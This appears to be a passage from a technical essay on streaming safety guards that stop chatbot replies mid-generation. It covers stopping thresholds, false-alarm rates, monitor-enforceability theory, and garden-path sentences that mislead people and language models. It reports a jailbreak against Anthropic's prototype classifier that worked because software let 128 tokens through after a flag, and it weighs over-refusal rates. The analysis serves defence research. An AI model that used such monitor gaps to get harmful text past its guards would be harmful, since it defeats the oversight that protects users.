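The earlier rule for stopping compared *v* × *e*, the probability of harm times the cost of showing it, with (1 − *v*) × *c*, the probability that the reply is safe times the cost of losing it. The two are equal when

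*v* = *c* / (*c* + *e*)

so the operator should stop the reply when the probability of harm is above this value. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If showing harmful text is nine times as bad as losing a safe reply, it falls to 0.1, and at 99 times as bad it falls to 0.01.

A buffer also lets the operator wait. Let *d* be the loss from the delay, and suppose that the next sentence will settle the question. Waiting then results in a loss of *d*, whatever that sentence contains. It is better than showing the text immediately if *v* × *e* > *d*, and better than stopping if (1 − *v*) × *c* > *d*.

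With *c* = 1, *e* = 9 and *d* = 0.05, waiting is the best choice for any probability between about 0.006 and 0.95. Without a buffer, the operator would have to stop every reply with a probability above 0.1. The next sentence often leaves some doubt, which narrows the range where waiting is best. But a short delay does so little harm compared with either mistake that waiting should still be best for most uncertain cases.

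The formula assumes the guard's score is the true probability of harm in the operator's own traffic, where harmful replies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and the guard catches 92.6% of harmful replies and wrongly stops 0.1% of safe ones. The first rate is the share of harmful replies the larger StreamGuard stopped on time. The second is the refusal rate Cunningham and colleagues aimed for on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. No single guard has necessarily achieved both.

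Of a million replies, 1,000 are harmful and the guard stops 926 of them. It also stops 999 of the 999,000 safe replies. Only 926 of its 1,925 stops are right, or about 48%. The share depends heavily on how common harm is:

| Harmful replies | Correct stops per million replies | Wrong stops per million replies | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,260 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 926 | 999 | 48% |
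| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 1,000 | 8% |

Stopping replies can be worthwhile even when fewer than half of the stops are correct. In the middle row, the stops prevent 926 × *e* of harm and do 999 × *c* of harm by losing safe replies, so they are worthwhile as long as showing harmful text is at least 1.08 times as bad as losing a safe reply. However, that ratio is based on an average over all stops. Replies that score just above the threshold are less likely to be harmful than those with the highest scores, and stopping them may do more harm than it prevents.

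A second check considerably raises the share of stops that are correct. *PGuard*'s second guard cleared about three-quarters of the false alarms on everyday replies. If a second guard cleared the same share here and lost 3% of the correct stops, 898 correct stops and 250 wrong ones would remain, so 78% of the stops would be correct.

### Anthropic's error rates in 2025

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype classifier designed to resist determined attackers, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. If one reply in 1,000 had been harmful, the classifier would have blocked at least 439 safe replies for every harmful one it stopped. An operator would accept that only if showing a harmful reply were more than 439 times as bad as losing a safe one. This is conceivable for replies about weapons that could kill thousands of people. But few users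 would stay with a chatbot that refused so often, and Sharma and colleagues call the refusal rate impractically high.

A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 additional refusals. The researchers had adjusted the thresholds and greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects used to generate training examples. This figure is not directly comparable with the prototype's, because the later classifiers covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, so most of the improvement did not come from the narrower subject.

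They also checked whether the later version stopped harmful replies soon enough. They took 10,000 replies to attempted attacks and cut each flagged reply at the token where the output classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A judge model found that 117 of the shortened replies were already harmful, so the stop came too late in 1.17% of attempts. In another 3.3%, the system blocked nothing.

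The 1.17% figure understates how often the output classifier alone stops a reply late, because the 10,000 attempts include some that a separate classifier blocked on the basis of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The test also counted every token up to the stop as seen by the user, so even a short buffer might have kept some of the harmful text off the screen.

A correct verdict is no use if the software keeps sending text after it. One outside tester attacking the prototype seemed to have found a method that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced the method's success to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

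## Which verdicts can later words overturn?

Guards trained for boundary detection, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, treat harm as permanent, whereas StreamGuard's training target can fall as a reply continues. After "Stop taking your insulin once you feel well", many of the sampled continuations may be harmful. If the reply continues "some videos say. They are wrong", nearly all of the continuations sampled from there will be safe, and the target drops towards 0. But Kavumba and colleagues count a reply as unsafe after two unsafe predictions in a row, so a later drop doesn't change the verdict in their tests.

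Neither treatment suits every reply, because later text can do very different things to a prefix.

### Six ways to revise a prefix

| What the later text adds | Prefix | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| A different grammatical structure | While the children eat the holly berries | should stay out of reach. |
| A negation | Take the two medicines together | under no circumstances. |
| Another sense of a word | Shoot the bride first, then her parents, | and check the light before each photo. |
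| A source | Stop taking your insulin once you feel well, | some videos say. They are wrong. |
| A story | "I know where you live, and I'm coming tonight," | wrote the tooth fairy. |
| A warning | Your account closes today unless you send us your password. | Delete any message like this. |

Up to the word "berries", the sentence seems to describe children eating holly berries, which are poisonous. But "should" needs a subject, and only the berries can be it, so the reader has to go back and end the first clause at "eat". With late negation, "under no circumstances" reverses the command to take the medicines together without changing its structure.

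Ambiguous words cause less trouble than the table suggests, because the guard also receives the prompt. If the user asked about wedding photography, the meaning of "shoot" is clear from the start. Even so, Lenin and colleagues list false alarms on "shoot" in photography, "crack" as the name of a pastry and "coke" as a drink.

Reanalysis, negation and word sense all change what the prefix means. A source, a story or a warning keeps the meaning but changes how the writer is using it. The sentence about the tooth fairy still describes someone coming tonight, but nobody is threatening the user. Naming a source is the weakest of these, because "some videos say" reports the advice without judging it. The user needs "They are wrong" to know that the advice is bad.

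How soon the revision follows the prefix also varies. "Should" comes immediately after "berries", so a guard that waits for the end of the sentence never has to judge the misleading part alone. The password message is a complete sentence and the warning comes in the next one, so the same guard would judge the message without the warning.

### Content and stance

Whether any of these revisions changes the verdict depends on the policy. Some policies cover content, and prohibit text such as usable instructions or private data because of what someone could do with it. Others cover stance, and prohibit threats, hate, encouragement to do something dangerous, or false claims, which depend on what the writer is asserting or urging.

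One way to tell whether later words can overturn a verdict is to imagine the writer quoting the passage and condemning it. "Anna's number is 555-0142, and nobody should ever publish it" still publishes the number, but "People from that village are all thieves, my grandfather used to say, and he was wrong" is no longer an attack on the village. Similarly, a threat made by a character in a story threatens nobody, but if the character recites a working poison recipe, the reader can still follow it.

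Later text can also occasionally show that seemingly harmful content is harmless. If the reply goes on to explain that 555-0142 is reserved for films, it has revealed nothing about Anna. This is rare because the later text must show that the information was never real or no longer works.

The insulin advice falls under stance because it combines a false claim with encouragement, and the six hacking steps in FineHarm fall under content.

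Lenin and colleagues' policy is mostly about content. Their guard's instructions define an unsafe reply by "operational uplift", meaning practical help in doing harm, and treat academic or defensive framing as safe. A rude reply that offers no such help also counts as safe, so they left out a benchmark of insults and slurs. A latched verdict suits this policy fairly well. But a developer who used the same latch to enforce a ban on hate speech would stop many replies that quote a slur to reject it.

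Benchmarks can hide these reversals. In SingStreamBench, which the Sing Team labelled prefix by prefix, a reply counts as safe only if every prefix that ends at a sentence boundary is safe. If the judge flags the first sentence of the password message, the reply cannot count as safe, even if the judge clears it once the warning is included. The benchmark does contain safe replies designed to trigger false alarms, including refusals of dangerous requests and safe endings to openings that elsewhere lead to harm. But these replies are harmless throughout, so a guard can score perfectly without ever reversing a verdict.

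### What a guard can enforce by stopping

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in programs that monitor other programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, distinguish two kinds of rule about how a program runs. A safety property prohibits some "bad thing", such as two processes changing the same file at once. ("Safety" is a technical term here and does not mean that a reply is harmless.) The bad thing has to happen at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can make up for it. Applied to a reply *r*, the definition is:

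if *r* breaks the rule, then *r* has a prefix *p* such that *p* + *c* breaks the rule for every continuation *c*

The rule "Never reveal Anna's real phone number" meets this definition. If a reply breaks the rule, *p* is the text up to and including the last digit, and every continuation of *p* contains the number.

"Never leave bad advice uncorrected" is a liveness property rather than a safety property, because the model can always add a correction. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and any prefix can be extended to satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider prove that every rule about single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. A moderation policy for single replies can therefore always be split into a part about what must never appear and a part about what must eventually appear.

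Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, later worked out what a monitor can enforce if all it can do is halt the program it is watching. Translated to replies, the argument has three steps:

1. The guard has to decide from the text so far, because it can't see the rest.
2. If a prefix breaks the rule as it stands, the guard must prohibit it, even if some continuation would make the reply acceptable. The reply might end right there.
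3. By prohibiting the prefix, the guard also prohibits all of its continuations. It therefore enforces the rule exactly only if every one of those continuations breaks the rule too.

A halting monitor can exactly enforce only safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is a shop that takes a customer's payment. A monitor can block everything the shop does except delivering the goods, but it can't make the shop deliver, because the shop can do nothing. Similarly, a guard can stop a reply that quotes bad advice and then changes the subject, but stopping the reply doesn't add the missing correction.

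A guard cannot check some policies from a single reply, even a complete one. For example, it would have to compare many replies to tell whether a chatbot is equally willing to joke about men and women.

### The cost of a stricter rule

An operator can still use a halting guard for a policy about stance by enforcing a stricter rule, for example that no prefix may contain uncorrected bad advice. Any reply that obeys the stricter rule also obeys the original policy. But Schneider warns that a stricter rule may prohibit runs that the original policy allows, and in the extreme case it prohibits everything.

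Suppose a chatbot writes 900 replies about health myths that are all acceptable when complete, but in 200 of them it states the myth before signaling that it is false. A guard that judged every prefix perfectly would still stop those 200 replies, or 22%. Better training can't lower that figure, because the guard already judges every prefix correctly.

A halting guard could let through far more replies that correct dangerous claims if developers trained the chatbot to name the source before the claim. For example, "Some videos say you can stop taking insulin. They are wrong" tells the user the same thing as a reply that opens with the claim, but no prefix of it reads as the chatbot's own advice.

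Frost builds on Schneider's work. The program that ends a reply at "shape" before an "s" can follow has the same drawback on a small scale.

Schneider's result doesn't cover monitors with information about what the program will do next. Such information makes a monitor more powerful, but Schneider left open how much. A forecasting guard only estimates the model's next words. It can allow some acceptable replies that a strict prefix rule would stop, but it will sometimes be wrong, just as a parser will sometimes be wrong if it assumes that "Mary introduced" will not end in "no one".

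### What a guard gains by holding text back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study monitors that can suppress or insert actions as well as halt a program. Suppose a rule allows a program to perform an action twice or not at all, but not just once. A halting monitor has to stop the program at the first action, so it never allows the acceptable pair. A more powerful monitor holds back the first action while making it appear to the program to have gone through, then releases both when the second arrives.

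For programs that always finish, a monitor of this kind can enforce any rule about single runs, on two conditions. It must be able to decide whether each finite run is acceptable, and doing nothing must be acceptable. Chatbot replies always finish, so the result applies to them. After each word, the guard releases everything up to the latest point at which the reply could acceptably have ended. For the safe insulin reply, this works as follows:

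| Text so far ends at | Acceptable if the reply ended here? | What the user has received |
|---|---|---|
| "this." | yes | "Many people ask this." |
| "well," | no | "Many people ask this." |
| "say." | no | "Many people ask this." |
| "wrong" | yes | everything up to "wrong" |

In the harmful reply, the text never becomes acceptable again after "this.", so the user receives only that sentence.

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that acceptable runs come through unchanged. A streaming guard fails both requirements if it stops the safe insulin reply at "well" when the words are already on the screen, because the user is left with a fragment that breaks the rule and never gets the full reply, which obeyed it. Schneider's monitors are at least sound, since they act before the forbidden step takes effect.

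The theorem does not account for delay. If the correction comes in the last sentence, the user waits for almost the whole reply, as with a full-response guard. The theorem also assumes that the monitor always determines correctly whether the text so far is acceptable, which no learned guard does.

Some actions can't be held back. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the answer. The monitor can't hold the email and only simulate sending it, because the answer has to come from someone who received it. Text that the user has already read can't be taken back either.

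### The user reads the prefix first

A user may act on a prefix before the correction arrives, so the correction may not be the complete repair we have assumed so far. Suppose a pan of oil catches fire and the cook asks a voice assistant what to do. It answers, "Pour water on burning oil and the flames can reach the ceiling." The complete sentence is a good warning, but its first five words sound like an instruction, and a frightened person next to a sink may not wait for the rest.

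How much harm remains depends on whether the user can act before the correction arrives. At five words a second, "They are wrong" is complete 1.2 seconds after "well", long before the user could miss an injection. She could still lose her connection or stop reading before then, which is the same possibility that requires Schneider's monitor to prohibit the prefix. A quick correction hardly helps with slurs, because reading the word can hurt at once.

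A correction also does not delete what came before it. Milward and Cooper discuss speakers who abandon a sentence and start again, as in "Every boy took, uh ..., he should have taken a water bottle with him". The listener needs the abandoned words to know who "he" is. Similarly, "They are wrong" makes sense only to a user who remembers the videos' claims.

An operator who worries about this can judge what the reader sees at each moment instead of the whole reply, and require that the screen never show an uncorrected instruction to do something dangerous. This is a safety property, and an ideal guard could enforce it by halting, provided it checks the text before the user sees it. Stopping at "well" is then correct in both insulin replies, and the operator accepts that this cuts off the safe one.

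A guard has to check text before displaying it. Schneider gives the example of a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. This is a safety property, but no halting monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing. Similarly, a guard that checks text already on the screen can't undo what the user has read.

### When the stop removes the correction

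Stopping a reply early can also do more harm than letting it finish. If a guard ends the reply about passwords after its first sentence, the user is left with a convincing demand for a password and no warning. If the guard had done nothing, the user would have read the demand and then learned to delete it.

The earlier rules for stopping assumed that a stop prevents the harm. To drop that assumption, let *f* be the harm of leaving the user with the fragment, *u* the harm if the reply continues and never corrects it, and *b* the harm of reading it briefly before a correction. If *v* is the probability that no correction comes, stopping reduces the expected harm only if

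*f* < *v* × *u* + (1 − *v*) × *b*

In the insulin advice, the fragment already contains nearly everything dangerous. With made-up values of *f* = 8, *u* = 10 and *b* = 1, stopping helps only if *v* is above 7/9, or about 78%. Counting the value of a lost safe reply would raise that threshold.

A long recipe for a poison is different, because its first step is of little use alone. With *f* = 1, *u* = 10 and *b* = 1, stopping helps whenever the model might go on. Stopping is therefore much more reliable against instructions that take many sentences than against a single sentence of bad advice.

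The application can reduce *f* by adding text, just as Ligatti and colleagues' monitors can insert actions. Lenin and colleagues also list the option of having the application replace the rest of a stopped reply with a safe completion. In the insulin example, the software could add "This reply was cut off. Do not stop taking your insulin." If that lowers *f* from 8 to 3, stopping helps when *v* is above 2/9, or about 22%.

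This remedy works because added text can reverse a reply's stance, which is also why the verdict was uncertain. It doesn't help once a reply has published a phone number, because later text can't undo the disclosure.

### Languages that put the verb last

English usually puts a negation before the verb, so the negation in "Do not stop taking the medicine" is clear by the second word. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the clause and the negation after it. "Kusuri o nomu no o yamete kudasai" means "Please stop taking the medicine", and "Kusuri o nomu no o yamete wa ikemasen" means "You must not stop taking the medicine". The two sentences are identical up to "yamete", a form of the verb "stop", and only the ending shows whether the advice is dangerous.

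Japanese also puts the verb of saying after the words it reports, although a writer can start with a phrase meaning "according to some videos". Even German, which usually puts the main verb second, can leave the negation until the end. "Ich empfehle das Absetzen des Insulins nicht" translates word for word as "I recommend the stopping of the insulin not".

A guard that checks every token should therefore process more misleading prefixes in these languages than in English. No published moderation study seems to have measured this. The closest results come from Lenin and colleagues' multilingual guard, which they tested on the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages. F1 scores are out of 100.

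| Language | Usual place of the verb in a main clause | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | middle | 87.1 |
| German | second | 85.3 |
| Chinese | middle | 83.5 |
| Japanese | end | 83.4 |
| Korean | end | 82.5 |
| Thai | middle | 73.9 |
| Hindi | end | 64.2 |

Word order doesn't explain these scores. Japanese and Chinese score almost the same, Thai scores lower than Japanese or Korean, and Hindi scores far below Japanese and Korean even though all three put the verb last. The guard seems to be worse at Hindi generally. It wrongly flags 12.8% of safe replies in Hindi, compared with 4.7% in English, and misses 22.2% of harmful ones, compared with 4.6% in English, so the higher rate of false flags isn't clear evidence of a garden-path effect.

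The scores also don't measure timing, because they record only whether the guard flagged something at some point in the reply. Outside English, the training data doesn't mark where the harm begins. Every token of a harmful Japanese reply is labeled unsafe, including the first, so the guard could not learn from these labels that the danger in a sentence about medicine may depend on its last word.

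A direct test would use pairs of replies that differ only after "yamete", together with their English translations, and record the word at which a guard fires. It should also compare checking after every token with checking at the end of each sentence, as *SentGuard* does. A late negation in Japanese normally comes before the full stop, so a guard that waits for the end of the sentence would process the negation before giving a verdict.

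## Do language models recover from a wrong first reading?

A guard that waits for a correction before giving its verdict still has to use the correction properly. Many guards are fine-tuned language models, so how these models handle misleading sentences matters wherever a verdict depends on later words. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for much longer, and have found that readers often accept a correction without fully giving up their first reading.

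### How readers notice the mistake

In *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, Frazier and Rayner (1982) tracked the eyes of 16 students who read sentences such as "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a very short distance to him". Most readers first take "a mile" as the distance Jay jogs, because they prefer to attach each new phrase to the clause they are already reading. At "seems", they have to reinterpret it as the subject of a new clause. A comma after "jogs" would have prevented the mistake, so the researchers left out all commas.

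The students averaged 62.5 milliseconds per letter on these sentences, compared with 52.5 on matching sentences that continued with "this seems", where the first reading is correct. Nearly all of the difference came from sentences with a longer misleading phrase, such as "a mile and a half". Students averaged 68 milliseconds per letter on these and 50 on their matches, compared with 57 and 55 for the short versions. An error apparently takes longer to repair after the reader has built on it for several words.

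In the long misleading sentences, the students slowed down as soon as they reached the decisive words. Their eyes rested for an average of 236 milliseconds just before those words and 301 milliseconds on first reaching them. They had not slowed down in the ambiguous phrase, which suggests that they had not noticed a second possible reading. When their eyes moved back, they landed on the ambiguous phrase about half the time. Frazier and Rayner concluded that readers usually go straight to the source of the error instead of starting the sentence again.

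The students also answered almost every comprehension question correctly. But those questions covered arbitrary parts of the sentences, and few would have revealed whether a reader still believed the first reading.

### Misreadings that survive the correction

In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) had students read "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" and then asked directly about the misread part: "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The researchers counted "yes" as wrong because the sentence doesn't say what Bill hunted.

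Some readers will answer "yes" without having misread anything, because a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting that deer. The researchers measured this guessing with control sentences that caused no garden path. In some, Bill hunted something else ("While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods"), and in others the clauses were in the opposite order.

| Experiment | Wrong "yes" after a garden path | Wrong "yes" after a control sentence |
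|---|---|---|
| Words shown one at a time, 36 students | 47.6% | 26.2% |
| Whole sentence shown, 36 students | 36.1% | 13.5% |
| Clauses reversed in the control, verbs such as "hunt", 16 students | 75.0% | 49.0% |
| Clauses reversed in the control, verbs such as "dress", same 16 students | 65.6% | 12.5% |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence, because guessing can't easily explain it. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", Anna must be dressing herself. Nearly two-thirds of readers thought that Anna had dressed the baby when they read the sentence in this garden-path order, but few thought so when the baby came first in the sentence.

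Readers can make this mistake even when they work out the sentence's grammar. In another experiment, Christianson and colleagues used sentences in which Harry chews and a steak falls to the floor. In the garden-path order, students correctly said that the steak fell about 88% of the time, but they also said that Harry chewed it 62% of the time. Many of them must have taken "the steak" as the subject of "fell", as the grammar requires, and still believed that Harry chewed it.

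They were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. They kept the misreading less often when the rest of the sentence made it implausible. In the experiment that showed whole sentences, wrong answers fell from 36.1% to 21.2% when the deer "paced in the zoo" instead of running into the woods.

Slattery et al. (2013) list several later studies that also found lingering misreadings, though researchers disagree about the cause. Christianson and colleagues think readers stop repairing the sentence once the result seems good enough. Alternatively, the first and corrected readings may both stay in memory and compete.

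### When "not" comes first

Readers can have trouble with negation even when it comes before the words it reverses, leaving them nothing to revise. Researchers study this with scalp electrodes, which record a voltage change called the N400 about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The change is larger when the word fits badly with what came before.

In 1983, Ira Fischler and colleagues recorded this response while people judged whether simple sentences were true. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* gives these examples:

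| Sentence | True? | N400 at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A bee is an insect | yes | smaller |
| A bee is a truck | no | larger |
| A bee is not an insect | no | smaller |
| A bee is not a truck | yes | larger |

After "not", the true sentence produced the larger response. The response depended on how closely the last word was related to "bee", as if "not" were missing. Participants had less than a second to judge each sentence, according to *Dogs Cannot Bark*, so the experiment shows people's first reaction rather than their final understanding.

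Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas found a weaker version of the effect in 2010, using quantifiers. When rating whole sentences, readers found "Few farmers grow worms" more plausible than "Few farmers grow crops". But as they read, "worms" still produced a larger N400 than "crops" after "few". The difference was smaller than after "most", so readers had made some use of the quantifier by then, but not enough to reverse the difference.

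A suitable context can remove the delay. *Contrary to Expectations* describes a 2008 experiment in which Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg compared two kinds of negation. Useful negations rejected a plausible belief. An example is that scuba-diving isn't very dangerous with proper equipment. Pointless ones were statements nobody would need to make, such as that bulletproof vests aren't dangerous. False words produced a larger N400 than true ones in the useful negations, just as they do in sentences without "not", but the two responses were similar in the pointless ones.

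Like the scuba-diving sentence, "Do not stop taking your insulin" rejects something the user might believe, so people should have little difficulty using "not" in time. Brain responses don't show how a language model combines words, so we can't infer from them whether a guard would also use it in time.

### Surprisal

The usual way to compare a language model with human readers is to measure how unexpected each word is to the model. This quantity is called surprisal:

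surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | text so far)

A word's surprisal is 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and about 10 bits if the probability is 1/1,000. People generally read words with high surprisal more slowly, so researchers can use ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time each additional bit adds.

The same estimates correctly predict that readers slow down at "ran" in the sentence about the deer, because the word is much less expected without a comma after "hunted". But the predicted slowdown is far too small. Surprisal also gets the relative difficulty of different garden paths wrong, as Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, show with three types of sentence:

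| Sentence | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | lowest |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | middle |
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | highest |

The bottom sentence has the same structure as the one about the horse that fell. It means that somebody fed the lamb to the girl, and she remained calm. Surprisal predicted about as much difficulty for this type of sentence as for the easiest type.

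Zhou and colleagues argue that surprisal mixes two things. One is how much a word changes the model's beliefs about the structure of the sentence. The other is how unexpected that particular word is once the structure is clear. In this made-up example, both words have a surprisal of 10 bits:

| Word | Change in beliefs about structure | Unexpectedness of the word itself |
|---|---|---|
| "ran" after "While the man hunted the deer" | 3.8 bits | 6.2 bits |
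| A rare noun in an ordinary sentence | 0 bits | 10 bits |

Only "ran" makes a reader rebuild the sentence. If most high-surprisal words in ordinary text are like the rare noun, the slowdown per bit of surprisal estimated from that text will be low, and the predicted slowdown at "ran" will be too small.

The researchers therefore measured the change in structure separately. They trained a parser that gives a probability to every possible structure of a sentence, even when it has only the first few words. In its simplest form, the size of the update at a new word is

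update = sum over all structures *s* of *p*(*s*) × log₂(*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*))

where *q* is the probability before the word and *p* the probability after it. Suppose there are only two structures. If the probability of the object reading drops from 0.95 to 0.05, the update is 3.8 bits. If it drops only to 0.93, the update is about 0.005 bits.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on reading times from 2,000 people, with 24 sentences of each type. Only the update put the three types in the right order, out of the measures they compared. Versions of the formula that gave more weight to the most likely structures came closest to the human slowdowns, but all of them still predicted slowdowns that were too small. The update was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences within a type people would find hardest.

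Low surprisal at the decisive word could be a good sign for a guard, because it may mean that the model had kept the correct reading open, like Milward's parser, which follows several analyses in parallel. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, cites one study from that year that links the small predicted slowdowns to the number of analyses a model keeps open, and another that removed the gap with suitable training. But surprisal measures only the model's response to the decisive word, so researchers have to question the model to find out how it interprets the whole sentence.

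### The same questions for people and models

In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and language models the same comprehension questions about 228 sentences, half of them garden paths and half with the clauses reversed. A simple question checked basic understanding ("Did the deer run into the woods?"), and a harder one checked for the misreading ("Did the man hunt the deer?"). Ten people answered each question, and each person saw only one test sentence, so nobody could learn from practice.

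People answered 95.4% of the simple questions correctly but only 37.0% of the harder ones. The 37.0% figure includes the reversed sentences, so it doesn't measure garden-path errors alone. The researchers also scored "yes" as wrong throughout, although they note that the accurate answer about the deer is "not necessarily". For verbs such as "hunt", changing the noun mattered more than changing the order of the clauses. People were much less likely to say that the man had hunted a child than a deer. For verbs such as "wash", where the correct answer is "no", clause order made a clear difference.

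Like the people, the models did worse on garden paths than on reversed sentences, and worse when the misreading was plausible. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average accuracy, at 78%, followed by the largest Gemma 2 model at 74%. The people saw each word for less than half a second, whereas the models could access the complete sentence when they answered. Asking the models to reason step by step first made no significant difference.

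Much stronger models have appeared since o1-preview was released in 2024, so the 78% figure is weak evidence of what the best models can do now. The smaller models in the study are more relevant to streaming guards, which usually have well under ten billion parameters so that they can keep up with the text. Amouyal and colleagues found that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 behaved much like the human readers.

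Models made the same mistake without a leading question. Amouyal and colleagues asked them to split each sentence in two. For one sentence, the correct answer was "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models got more than 90% of the reversed sentences right, and all did worse on the garden-path sentences. The researchers also gave the sentences to the image generator DALL-E 3. For "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", it drew a boy washing a dog.

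### What an abandoned reading leaves behind

A misreading can also affect later text, even after the reader has ruled it out. Ding describes a 2006 experiment in which people read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object, as in the misreading, in 33.6% of completions, compared with 29.1% after a version with a comma.

Ding looked for the same influence in 24 open language models, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Each test began with a sentence about the deer or a similar one, followed by a fragment about something else. The question was whether the model would then treat "the baby" as the object of "washed":

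*L* = log P("While the nurse washed the baby") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

A higher *L* means that the model leans more toward the object reading. To separate the effect of the misreading from the effects of the comma and the verb, Ding used four versions of the first sentence. All of them start with "While the man" and end with "into the woods", and they differ only in the middle:

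| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that can take an object | hunted the deer ran | hunted, the deer ran |
| Verb that can't | slept the deer ran | slept, the deer ran |

Only the top left sentence leads the model to build the object reading and then abandon it. Subtracting the bottom sentence's *L* from the top sentence's in each column, and then the right column's difference from the left column's, leaves the part of *L* that requires both the missing comma and a verb that allows the object reading.

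In the main set of sentences, this leftover effect was above zero in all 22 models tested, and clearly above zero in 21. On average, it roughly doubled the odds of the object reading in the next sentence. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three-quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the man really does hunt the deer.

The corrected reading influenced the models' completions, as did the abandoned one. After a garden-path sentence, up to 29% of the completions were themselves garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with at most 2.4% after a sentence with a comma.

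Ding then tested ordinary corrections, which are closer to the case of a chatbot that states a claim and then rejects it. A typical text said that a meeting was on Thursday, and then "Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In the control version, a dinner was on Thursday instead, so the word "Thursday" appeared equally often. The retracted day still had an influence in eight of nine models. In those eight, its probability relative to the correct day was 1.8 to 10 times as high as in the control version.

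These figures are relative, so a model can still give the right answer nearly every time. If the odds of answering "Thursday" were 1 to 1,000 in the control version, a tenfold increase would raise them to 1 to 100. The effect would matter mainly when the right and wrong answers were already close in probability.

### What a left-to-right model can revise

Traces of the wrong first reading remain partly because of how these models process text. A causal model, the usual kind for chatbots, computes each word's hidden states from that word and the words before it, then stores them. Later words can draw on these stored states through a mechanism called attention, but can't change them.

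When the model reaches "ran", it has already computed its hidden states for "the deer" from "While the man hunted the deer". Those states are identical to the ones in a sentence where the man does hunt the deer. The states for "ran" and later words can include the correction, so the model can work out that the deer is the subject of "ran". However, it can still draw on the old states when it processes each later word.

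To test which of these states the leftover comes from, Ding replaced some of them with states from the version with a comma. Replacing the states of "the deer" reduced the leftover to an average of 37% of its original size across nine models, and to almost nothing in the two largest. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" instead left it intact on average. The abandoned reading therefore affects later text mainly through the states of words the model processed before the correction.

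Results for corrected statements varied more across models. In three of the nine models, including the two largest, the answer drew at least partly on the original statement. In the other six, the wrong day influenced the answer through later words, including the correction itself, which the model had processed after reading the wrong day.

The students' eye movements suggest that a person who reaches "ran" can go back and reread "the deer" with the right structure in mind. A causal model can only attend to the states it has already computed. Rerunning it on the same text doesn't help, because it produces the same states.

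A model that reads in both directions can revise its representation of an earlier word, because that representation depends on the words on both sides. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, studied one such model, RoBERTa, by rerunning it each time they added a word to a garden-path sentence. Its representation of an earlier word shifted sharply around the decisive words and then settled. Zhou and colleagues' parser also starts from RoBERTa and recomputes its analysis for each new prefix.

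This flexibility requires much more computation during streaming. A causal guard processes each token of a 300-token reply once, while a guard that rereads the whole prefix after every token processes 45,150 tokens in total (1 + 2 + … + 300). Checking only at the ends of sentences would require much less computation and would fit a system that already holds back one sentence at a time.

### From comprehension to a safety verdict

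None of these experiments tested a safety classifier. Their questions were about who hunted the deer or which day a meeting was on, whereas a guard has to decide whether a text is harmful. Earlier states stay fixed in any causal guard because of the model's design, but how much an abandoned reading affects the guard's score depends on its training.

Applying the results to guards assumes that further training doesn't remove the traces of the wrong first reading. Training could reduce them, since a guard trained on many replies that state a false claim and then reject it might learn to give the rejection nearly all the weight. But FineHarm contains few such replies.

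The inference also assumes that one sign of a lingering misreading predicts others. It may not, because Ding found that the sentences that most often led models to say that the man hunted the deer were not the ones that most influenced later text. If two tests of the same misreading give different results, we can't safely use either to predict a harm score.

In the safe insulin reply, the guard's states for "Stop taking your insulin once you feel well" can't reflect the later words "some videos say", but its states for "They are wrong" can reflect everything before them. Subject to those reservations, a reasonably good guard should give a lower score at "They are wrong" than at "well". If the guard's verdict is latched and it has already flagged the reply, the lower score doesn't change the verdict, even if the guard now interprets the reply correctly.

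If the software holds the text back and lets the guard withdraw a flag, the lower score becomes useful, but incomplete recovery could still cause a mistake. Suppose the score is 0.86 at "well" and the software releases the text once the score falls below 0.5. With full recovery, the score might drop to 0.30. If traces of the first reading kept it at 0.55, the software would delete a safe reply even though the guard had processed the correction in time. A full-response guard built on a causal model could make the same error, since it also processes the advice before the correction.

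Word order may therefore matter even to a guard that waits for the end of the reply. In "Some videos say you can stop taking insulin. They are wrong", the model processes "Some videos say" before "stop taking insulin", so its states for the advice can represent it as somebody else's claim. Naming the source first already helps a halting guard, and it might also leave other guards with less of a wrong reading to overcome.

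## Do streaming guards stop before the harm begins?

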